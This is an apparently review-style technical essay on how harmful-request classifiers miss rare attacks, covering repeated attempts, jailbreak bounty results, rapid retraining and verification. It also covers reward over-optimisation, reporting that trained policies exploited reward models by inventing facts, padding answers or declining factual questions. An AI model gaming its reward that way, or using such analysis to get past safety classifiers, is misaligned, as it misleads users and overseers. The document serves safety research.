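Suppose a classifier misses 5% of a familiar kind of harmful request, which makes up 99% of the total, and 80% of an unusual kind, which makes up the other 1%. Overall recall starts at 94%. Even though the classifier doesn't change, recall falls to 85% after one round, 41% after two and 22% after three, by which time the unusual kind makes up 98% of harmful requests. Real attackers will not follow this rule exactly, and some will give up, but recall should still fall.

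*Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that class frequencies do not constrain an attacker, who can target an image classifier's rare classes. In training a safety classifier, inverse-frequency weights would give a rare kind of attack more influence, but they would give just as much to an equally rare kind that the classifier already catches every time.

### Averages, listed groups and the worst input

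The balanced error weights every class equally, but it still averages over the examples within each class. A miss rate of 0.1% might mean that each harmful request has one chance in 1,000 of getting through, or that one request in 1,000 gets through every time. In the second case, whoever finds that request can reuse it and share it.

Group-robust optimisation replaces the average with the worst of a listed set of groups, which helps only with the groups on the list. Suppose that a listed group has a miss rate of $m$, and that an unlisted kind of request makes up a share $s$ of it. All that the group's result implies about the unlisted kind is

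$$\text{miss rate of the unlisted kind} \le \min\!\left(1, \frac{m}{s}\right).$$

If the miss rate for the group is 2%, a kind of input that makes up 1% of the group could get through every time. If a kind is missing from the data, its share $s$ is 0, and the group's miss rate puts no limit on how often that kind gets through.

Some evidence suggests that training on known attacks leaves gaps of this sort. In early experiments at Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) fine-tuned language models on attacks that had succeeded against those models. What the models learned did not reliably carry over to new settings, for instance from ordinary text to code, which was one reason the researchers built separate classifiers.

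### What repeated attempts do to a small miss rate

If each attempt gets through with probability $m$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-m)^n.$$

| Miss rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

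If a classifier misses one attack in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts will more likely than not get through at least once. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a miss rate of about 0.001%. Showing with 95% confidence that a classifier's miss rate is that low would take about 300,000 independent test attacks with no misses.

Real attempts are not independent, since many are small variations on one idea, and the chance that any succeeds depends on how they are related. If 1,000 attempts consist of 50 ideas with 20 versions each, and the versions of an idea either all work or all fail, the chance of at least one success drops from 63% to about 5%. The expected number of successes is still one, because an idea that works succeeds 20 times. Fewer attackers succeed, but those who do have a method that works repeatedly.

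Miss rates also differ between questions. Suppose the rate is 1% for a tenth of harmful questions and zero for the others, again averaging 0.1%. An attacker who needs the answer to one particular question, picked at random, has about a 10% chance of getting it in 1,000 attempts. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer can concentrate on the questions with the 1% miss rate and will almost certainly succeed. Sharma and colleagues saw such variation when they paid outsiders to attack their classifiers. For one of their ten target questions, only four reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer, while for another, more than 30 did.

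An attacker who learns from failed attempts is more likely to succeed on later ones. If each attempt's chance of success rises steadily from 0.1% to 0.5% over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95%.

Dependence also helps an attacker who needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a complex scientific process in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, an attacker who needs ten detailed answers has about a 0.6% chance of getting them all. If the attacker's method works on every question or on none, the chance is 60%. They therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on the great majority of questions in a domain.

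### Rebalancing under attack: evidence from images

Image classifiers provide the most direct evidence on whether long-tailed methods help against an attacker. Adversarial training looks for a tiny change $\delta$ to each training image that raises the loss as much as possible, then trains on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

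$\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and $\epsilon$ limits how much any pixel can change. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combined this with the usual corrections for imbalance on CIFAR-10, at an imbalance ratio of 50. The last two columns show accuracy on images altered by a weaker and a stronger attack.

| Correction | Unaltered images | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
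|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 29.3% | 28.2% |
| Class-balanced sampling | 58.6% | 25.1% | 24.3% |
| Effective-number weights with focal loss | 64.3% | 34.5% | 29.0% |
| Retrained classifier | 70.9% | 29.8% | 28.6% |
| Weight normalisation | 72.7% | 36.6% | 29.8% |
| Post-hoc logit adjustment | 74.3% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
| Adjusted loss | 74.5% | 32.5% | 30.6% |

Both forms of logit adjustment raised accuracy on unaltered images by about 12 points, but raised accuracy under the stronger attack by little more than 2. A network without adversarial training scored 77.2% on unaltered images and 0% under the stronger attack. Rebalancing the classes evidently corrects for class frequency but does little to make it harder for an attacker to push an image across a class boundary.

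The weaker attack makes some methods look better than they are. Weight normalisation appeared to add more than 7 points, and most of that gain disappeared under the stronger attack. Wu and colleagues traced the false gain to the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves the predictions unchanged but can disrupt the gradients that the weaker attack relies on. If a developer changes a safety classifier's scores, an automated attack that uses those scores could likewise make the classifier look better than it is.

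More varied data helped more than any of these corrections. Wu and colleagues' method, RoBal, adds several components to adversarial training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) found that the logit-adjusted loss alone did about as well. Both methods scored 29.5% under the stronger attack in a smaller network. When Yue and colleagues added random image augmentation, the simpler method beat RoBal by 6.66 points in a larger network. Almost no single type of augmentation improved robustness, so they credit the variety of the examples. Earlier studies on balanced data had found that augmentation alone did not improve robustness.

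Zhang and colleagues instead train rare classes against larger changes. If the largest class is $K_y$ times the size of class $y$, they set the limit for that class to

$$\epsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon + \alpha\,\epsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{j} \pi_j\sqrt{\log K_j}},$$

where $\pi_j$ is the share of training examples in class $j$. The average limit over the training set stays at $\epsilon$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the largest class trains against changes half the usual size, and rarer classes against progressively larger ones. The method also increases the changes gradually during training. On CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 10, it raised accuracy under attack from 18.8% to 23.3% for the smallest 80% of classes, compared with adversarial training that used the adjusted loss and augmentation. Even so, the attack still succeeded on more than three-quarters of those images.

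These experiments do not show how to apply the methods to text. A picture of a cat still looks like a cat after a small change to every pixel, but text has no comparable measure of distance between two requests with the same purpose. Augmentation is probably the easiest part to adapt.

### Generating examples from written categories

Sharma and colleagues generate training examples from a constitution, a written list of the categories of content that the classifier should block or allow:

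1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless responses.
2. The developers transform these texts in many ways, including translation, paraphrase and known styles of attack.
3. A language model writes further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. The developers add large collections of ordinary harmless text and fine-tune the classifiers on everything.

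The harmless categories keep the classifier from blocking whole subjects. For chemical weapons, they include explanations of school chemistry and of the properties of household chemicals.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to get past it, of whom about 183 were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No reported method got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. One had seemed to, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged a response.

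The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, which made it impractical to deploy. An improved version focused on chemical weapons added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. It blocked more than 95% of 5,681 attack attempts of types left out of its training augmentation, while the language model alone blocked 14%. This is strong evidence of generalisation, but the set of attempts was fixed, and the bounty participants never searched this version for weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues also set its thresholds using their dataset of attack attempts, so the 95% figure may be slightly too high.

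At a fixed false positive rate, the classifiers generally caught more attacks when they trained on more data and when that data included more types of transformation. Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam probes, by contrast, got worse when they trained on too many generated examples. The written categories and the transformations probably explain the difference, because they vary the generated text in ways that asking for more examples would not.

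*HaloGuard 1.0* uses a more detailed list, with 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, Astroware AI generated harmless counterparts that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the user's intent, so the classifier cannot rely on alarming words. The company also keeps attacking the classifier and adding the results to the training data. Finer subcategories make it less likely that a listed category contains a kind of harm the list misses. But the list mainly covers what people ask for, and attackers can also change how they ask.

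### Retraining on newly found attacks

A developer can also plan for some attacks to succeed and try to block each new kind soon after it appears. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a guard can learn from a single example of each kind. They had a language model attempt 1,000 variations on one successful attack from each of six kinds, then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the results and ordinary chatbot requests. They then set its threshold so it refused no more than before.

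The attacks' success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same six kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on modified versions that the guard had not seen. A method that blocked attacks by matching text patterns also did well on the original kinds, but much less well on the modified ones.

Peng and colleagues also tested oversampling by repeating the observed attack until the training set was as large as it would have been with generated variations. Attacks then succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over the original and modified kinds, compared with 1.3% when the guard trained on the variations. This is the closest counterpart in safety work to the finding that a network trained on repeated photographs learns their backgrounds.

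Peng and colleagues chose the modified attacks in advance, so nobody adapted to the retrained guard. They warn that attackers who know how the system retrains might find ways to exploit it. The approach also relies on noticing successful attacks quickly. If a new kind of attack gets through 50 times a day and the developer takes four days to find it and retrain, the system will have given 200 harmful answers by then. That may be tolerable for insults, but Peng and colleagues say rapid response alone may not be enough when a single answer could do great damage.

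### Proving that a classifier has no gaps

Attacking a classifier can show that it has weaknesses, but a failed attack does not show that it has none. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, look for mathematical guarantees instead. They leave aside the text and most of the network, and check only the last layer, which turns a representation $x$ into a probability of harm $\sigma(w^\top x + b)$. They run known harmful prompts through the network and draw a box around the resulting representations, with a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ in each dimension. The lowest logit anywhere in the box is

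$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b.$$

If $\sigma(z_{\min})$ is above the decision threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. Suppose there are two dimensions, with weights 2 and $-1$ and no constant. The box runs from 1 to 3 in the first dimension and from 0 to 4 in the second. Its centre has a logit of 2, or a probability of 0.88. Its worst corner has a logit of $-2$, or a probability of 0.12, so the box fails the check at a threshold of one half.

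Kezins and colleagues trained three toxicity classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and used 10,000 harmful prompts to define boxes. All three classifiers failed, both with one large box and with several smaller ones. The Llama classifier failed despite an AUROC of 0.994 and perfect recall on a test with 100 harmful prompts.

These failures are less informative than they seem. Some of the prompts used to draw the boxes had scores of 0.07 or lower. A single box around all the prompts has to contain those points, so it was bound to fail, and running the classifiers on the 10,000 prompts would have revealed the same misses. A box also covers a lot of empty space that may not correspond to any real text. Still, the classifiers had perfect recall on 100 prompts but clear misses among 10,000, which is a useful warning about small tests.

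Kezins and colleagues also offer a probabilistic version, which fits one or more bell-shaped distributions to the representations and calculates how much of the fitted distribution lies above the threshold. That share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but its precision on the test implies that it then flagged 59 of the 100 harmless prompts.

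A figure like 90% is another average over known kinds of harm, and an attacker would look for the other 10%. Neither type of guarantee covers kinds of harm missing from the original prompts. Even if the last layer passes a check, the rest of the network could still give a newly worded harmful request the same representation as a harmless one.

### Raising the cost of the search

Better coverage of known harms helps against attackers because finding the remaining gaps takes time and skill. If searching took no effort, attackers would always find whatever gap was left, and better coverage would achieve little. If attempts are independent and the miss rate is $m$, an attacker needs $1/m$ attempts on average, so cutting the miss rate from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the average from 1,000 to 10,000.

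Blocking known kinds of attack also forces people to find new ones. Sharma and colleagues say that none of the successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks, which work on models without classifiers. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in how the programme graded answers, and the researchers believe those answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* measured how vulnerable four systems were to attack, starting with one built on the 2025 design. The table counts serious vulnerabilities, meaning methods that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

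| System | Attack queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and response judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The newer systems had fewer vulnerabilities while refusing less ordinary traffic, so they did not achieve this by lowering the threshold. Their exact ranking is uncertain because the counts are small. At the old system's rate, treating queries as independent, 198,000 queries would yield one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. The combined results are better evidence of an improvement, since the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and the old rate would predict about 19. The bounty rules and some of the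 questions also changed between tests.

The time needed to find a weakness followed a similar but less regular pattern. Participants found four methods that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, and each took 27 hours on average to find. They found one such method for the second system, after 100 hours. The only serious vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find and did not work on every question.

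Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested two attacks that had worked on the old design by using them to ask Claude Opus 4 difficult but harmless science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

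Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Automation means each attempt takes less effort, so developers have a reason to limit the number of attempts as well as the miss rate. At a miss rate of 0.1%, suspending an account after ten independent attempts keeps its chance of at least one success to about 1%, compared with 63% if it can make 1,000. The limit is much less effective if the attacker can easily open another account.

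## When optimisation searches for a reward model's errors

A reward model's errors can do damage even if nobody attacks it. Developers use its scores to train a language model (the policy) or to choose the best of several responses. Both procedures favour responses with high scores, whether those responses are good or the reward model overrates them. Researchers call it reward over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

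*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early case at OpenAI, where Paul Christiano's team accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, so the policy learned to steer every text towards one. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model overrated apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed.

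### One overrated response in 10,000

Suppose a reward model ranks responses correctly, except that 1 in 10,000 gets an undeserved bonus large enough to put it above all the others. Only about 1 test pair in 5,000 contains such a response, so the bonus lowers test accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. But choosing the highest-scoring response from a set of samples will select one with the bonus whenever the set contains one. The chance of that rises from about 0.1% for 10 samples to 63% for 10,000, by the same arithmetic as for an attacker's repeated attempts.

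Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Under the optimal policy with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, a reward bonus of $B$ multiplies the odds of an overrated response by $e^{B/\beta}$. If overrated responses otherwise score like the rest, a bonus of $5\beta$ raises their share of the output from 0.01% to 1.5%, and a bonus of $10\beta$ to 69%.

### Rare inputs and top scores

The tail of a preference dataset, meaning its rare topics, is easy to confuse with the top end of the reward distribution, meaning the highest-scoring responses to any prompt, common or rare. Questions about explosives may be rare, but most answers to them have middling scores. Requests for packing lists may be common, but the dataset may contain very few comparisons between two excellent lists, and giving rare topics more weight doesn't help a reward model choose between them.

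Best-of-$n$ selection depends almost entirely on the top end. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank the responses to a prompt by score, from $u=0$ to $u=1$, and write $Q(u)$ for the average true value at each rank. The expected true value of the selected response is then

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

With 64 samples, the selected response has a 47% chance of coming from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that taking more samples can make the result worse only if $Q$ decreases somewhere. They also prove that a defect confined to the top share $\delta$ of scores can change $V(n)$ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ times the range of true values. A developer who tests 100 responses per prompt therefore learns little about the best of 10,000.

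### Why a high score selects for error

Let the score be $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ an independent error that averages zero. If both follow normal distributions, the expected true value at a given score is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \big(u-\mathbb{E}[V]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

When true value and error have equal variances, on average half of a high score's distance above the mean is error. If both standard deviations are 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses scores about 4.6 above the mean, but its true value is only about 2.3 above. The remaining 2.3 is error, compared with an average of zero for a random response. Selection still raises the expected true value, and drawing more samples never lowers it.

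That reassurance depends on extreme errors being very rare. Suppose half of all responses are good ($V=1$) and half are bad ($V=0$). To score 10, a good response needs an error of 9 and a bad one needs an error of 10. The table shows the chance that a response with a given score is good under three error distributions: a normal distribution with standard deviation 1; a Laplace distribution with scale 1, whose tail shrinks exponentially; and a power law whose density falls as $1/x^3$.

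| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 73% | 52% |

Power-law errors are heavy-tailed. An error of 40 is nearly as common as an error of 39, so a very high score is almost no evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues prove that, when true values are bounded and errors are independent, the effect of drawing more samples depends on the tail of the error distribution. The selected sample's true value approaches the best possible value with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and falls back to that of a random choice with heavier-tailed errors.

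Errors without heavy tails can still mislead selection if they are larger for bad responses. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models selection as a competition between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. At a score of 6, incorrect answers are about 1,500 times as dense as correct ones. With enough samples, picking the highest-scoring answer would be worse than picking one at random.

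*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors also undermine the KL penalty. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A policy that gives responses with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases raises its average reward by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of roughly 0.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With errors above a million in 1 case in 100,000, the gain is at least as large and the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. The penalty barely increases, and nearly all the outputs stay the same, so they are no better than before. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, the paper proves that loosening the penalty can raise true value without limit, provided true value is itself light-tailed and unbounded.

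According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-$n$ avoids this extreme failure for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards because its expected score can grow only as a power of $\log n$. But the response it selects can still end up no better than one chosen at random.

### What experiments have measured

Human labels are too expensive for measuring over-optimisation in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label response pairs, trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

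$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed it on 60,000.

Independent normal errors cannot produce such a peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs that move outside the reward model's training distribution. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more.

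More recent results vary with the task. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters from current open model families. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not accounted for by gold reward. Gold reward mostly levelled off rather than collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

Each policy learned to produce whatever its reward model overrated. One reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent books, towns and laws in response to 97% to 100% of test questions. Another gave higher scores to displays of diligence. The two policies trained on it invented such facts less often, but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

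Gui and colleagues found fewer failures in public data with 32 responses per prompt. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations, responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. All six involved writing code. Choosing the response that the reward model Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 gave correct code 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing one at random.

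That result complicates a reassuring finding by Kwa and colleagues, who had earlier tested two reward models, including a Starling model of the same size, and found score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. But we can't tell from the shape of the distribution whether the highest scores belong to good responses. In Gui and colleagues' data, the spread of the top scores poorly predicted which combinations would benefit from fewer samples. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this almost as well as their own measure of the top end, so average accuracy is still useful.

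Validation performance can mislead developers when they compare reward models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before giving a verdict. On validation tasks, they consistently beat versions that answer directly, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy is trained against them.

It also matters whether a reward model overrates or underrates responses. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately degraded checkers, while an exact checker scored every output. One checker that gave credit too easily lowered true reward in every replication, significantly in most, and another did more damage. Underrating hides good responses but gives the policy no false reward to pursue.

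### Accuracy among the best responses

In *Chasing the Tail*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Zhang and colleagues ask which errors matter most. They replace each response's true value with its rank among the starting policy's responses, from 0 to 1, and let a function $f$ turn true ranks into proxy ranks. The policy's average win rate against the starting policy is then

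$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du, \qquad\text{where}\quad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}.$$

The exponential gives the highest proxy ranks most of the influence, and the KL divergence depends only on $\beta$. The table shows the formula's results for four reward models at three strengths of optimisation.

| Reward model | 0.65 nats | 2.0 nats | 3.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct everywhere | 80.7% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
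| Bottom 10% in reverse order | 80.7% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Top 10% in reverse order | 80.3% | 92.3% | 91.0% |
| Only the top 10% in the right order | 49.3% | 84.2% | 99.0% |

Errors in ranking the worst responses make no visible difference, but errors in ranking the best ones do little harm at first and then cancel the benefit of further optimisation. A reward model that ranks the top tenth of responses correctly and reverses the order of the rest is useless for weak optimisation but nearly perfect for strong optimisation.

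The theory leaves out the worst failures. With the top tenth reversed, very strong optimisation only brings the win rate back down towards 90%, because even the worst response in that group beats 90% of the starting policy's responses. The function $f$ gives equally good responses the same score, so it cannot represent a reward model that scores an invented fact above an honest answer of the same quality. It also cannot represent one that overrates a kind of response the starting policy never produces.

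A weak starting policy rarely writes excellent responses for a reward model to train on, so Zhang and colleagues took pairs of medical answers from a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on them. The policy trained with this reward model won 22.4% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, compared with 26.8% when the pairs came from the starting policy. Combining both sources raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts, stayed at about 0.303.

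Zhang and colleagues suspect that the stronger model's answers taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to a language model judge. Those answers also differ from anything the policy writes at first, so learning to rank them may not help the reward model rank the policy's own answers. The experiment used only 5,000 prompts, and they note that others have succeeded with up to 20 million examples.

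Their alternative is a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt with weights from 1 to 3. They refine it as follows:

1. A language model writes initial criteria from the prompt alone.
2. Stronger models write candidate answers, and the current rubric scores them.
3. A language model compares the two highest-scoring candidates and adds or revises criteria to separate them.
4. The process repeats with the new rubric.

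During training, a smaller language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. In one medical example, two strong answers tied at 18 points out of 20. A new criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis helped separate them, since only one answer mentioned such imaging. The stronger models' answers influence the reward only through these criteria, so their style has less effect.

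The table shows each trained policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. "Good" and "great" describe the model that wrote the candidate answers.

| Training | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| Imitating great answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
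| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Same, from varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Better and more varied candidates helped on all three sets of prompts. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, which probably favours the method. The HealthBench score, a more independent check, rose from 0.300 with the initial rubric to 0.351 with the best one. In longer runs, performance peaked early and declined rapidly with the simpler rubrics, while the best rubrics delayed the decline until late in training.

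Counting ties as errors, accuracy among strong answers rose from 40.3% with the initial rubric to 49.2% with four great pairs. It fell to 47.9% with varied candidates, although these produced the best policy. Accuracy on strong answers therefore explains much, but not all, of the policy improvement.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026), a later study by some of the same authors, found a serious weakness in rubrics. The researchers trained policies on medical and science questions and had three frontier models check the results. When a weak model applied the medical rubrics during training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong model, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

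But even the policy trained with the strong model got worse in ways the rubrics did not cover. Judges using the medical rubrics preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while the same judges without rubrics preferred the original policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong, and about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, while under 9% rewarded correctness or leaving something out.

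### Is reward hacking a long-tail failure?

*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* argues that reward hacking (exploiting errors in a reward) is "fundamentally a longtail generalization failure". On this view, a reward model's unreliable scores for rare situations are blind spots that the policy moves towards. Among other measures, the paper proposes a weight for tail examples that rises with the training step $t$:

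$$w_t = \min(1,\;\eta\,t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed. With $\eta = 0.001$, the weight reaches 1 after 1,000 steps. This resembles deferred reweighting, but the weight never goes above 1, whereas inverse-frequency weights for rare classes can be far larger. The proposed loss also needs a numerical target reward for each response, which preference pairs do not supply. The paper reports no experiments.

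Some evidence fits the argument. Wang and colleagues measured the share of the gain in proxy reward under best-of-64 selection that was not matched by a gain in gold reward. This share fell from 42% to 17% when they increased the preference data from 5,000 pairs to 80,000. More data covers more rare cases, but it also improves a reward model in other ways.

But policies also exploit errors on common features. Length and formatting appear throughout preference data, and both accounted for some of the unearned reward in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The questions about nonexistent things were unusual, but the two policies already answered 83% and 95% of them with invented facts before reinforcement learning, and training against the reward model made this more common.

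A stronger objection is that the policy creates inputs that no fixed dataset contains. If the starting policy writes a certain kind of response once in a billion samples, a dataset of 100,000 pairs will almost certainly have no examples of it to upweight. Yet a policy that always produced that kind of response could have a KL divergence of as little as 21 nats from the starting policy. Wang and colleagues followed their policies out to 64 nats. In one setting, average response length grew from 218 to 847 tokens.

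Reward hacking is a generalisation failure in the broad sense that the reward model scores new inputs wrongly. Calling it a long-tail failure is useful when relevant examples exist but are scarce. If training leads the policy to produce outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, the developer needs new labels, a more conservative reward, or a limit on how much the policy can change.

### Labelling the policy's own outputs

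The most direct remedy is to sample from the trained policy, label the new responses, retrain the reward model and optimise again. This adds labelled examples of what the policy now produces, including kinds of response that did not exist when the first dataset was collected.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of iterated RLHF with small models and a gold reward model as the labeller. Over-optimisation shrank over the rounds, mostly in the first three, but some remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the pooled data from every round worked much better than using only the latest data. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was also safer, because policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

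Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns from additional rounds. If their formula holds within each round, splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$, while going from three to four adds only $0.29\,\beta d$.

Labels can also be added during training. Wang and colleagues checked a random share of responses, replacing the proxy reward with the gold reward and subtracting a penalty when the proxy had overrated the response by more than a set amount. They varied the share checked while keeping the expected penalty the same. Checking 2% of responses with severe penalties gave a win rate of 67.2% over the starting policy, barely above the 66.6% without checks. Checking 20% with mild penalties gave 71.4%. Very large, rare penalties let a few responses dominate each update, much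 as extreme class weights do.

Checking only the responses on which two reward models disagreed strongly gave 73.1% with fewer than half as many checks. There was weak evidence that the policy learned to keep its responses just below the disagreement threshold. Frequent checks by human labellers would also be expensive, since 20% of the responses in one run is about 61,000.

### Ensembles and pessimism

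A pessimistic reward lowers the score of responses the reward model is unsure about. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common ways to combine scores from several reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. If three models all give one response a 2 and give another 5, 1 and 0, both responses average 2, but the first scores higher under the other two methods.

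An ensemble of reward models helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three models each overrate 1 response in 10,000 independently, all three overrate the same response once in a trillion. If they share the error, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000 and the ensemble gives no protection. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that using different seeds or models does not guarantee different errors on the responses that optimisation reaches. Ensembles do better when their members differ in pretraining than when they differ only in fine-tuning.

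Wang and colleagues scored responses with two reward models that had different pretraining, and used the lower score as the reward. This gave a win rate of 61.4%, lower than the 66.6% for a single reward model. Both models were trained on the same preference data and neither could verify facts, so they may have shared their most important errors. The comparison covers one pair of small reward models and two training runs.

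Pessimism has stronger support in best-of-$n$ selection. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-$n$ can get worse once $n$ passes a threshold, and propose a selection rule that stops favouring higher scores beyond a set point. The rule's guarantee does not weaken as $n$ grows, and in tests on school mathematics problems it stayed accurate while best-of-$n$ became less accurate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also proves, in a simplified model, that pessimism strictly improves on best-of-$n$ if set up correctly.

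No selection rule can fully make up for a bad reward model. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. Suppose the ideal response appears once in $C$ samples, with $C$ at least 16. Huang and colleagues show that in the worst case any method falls short of the ideal by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

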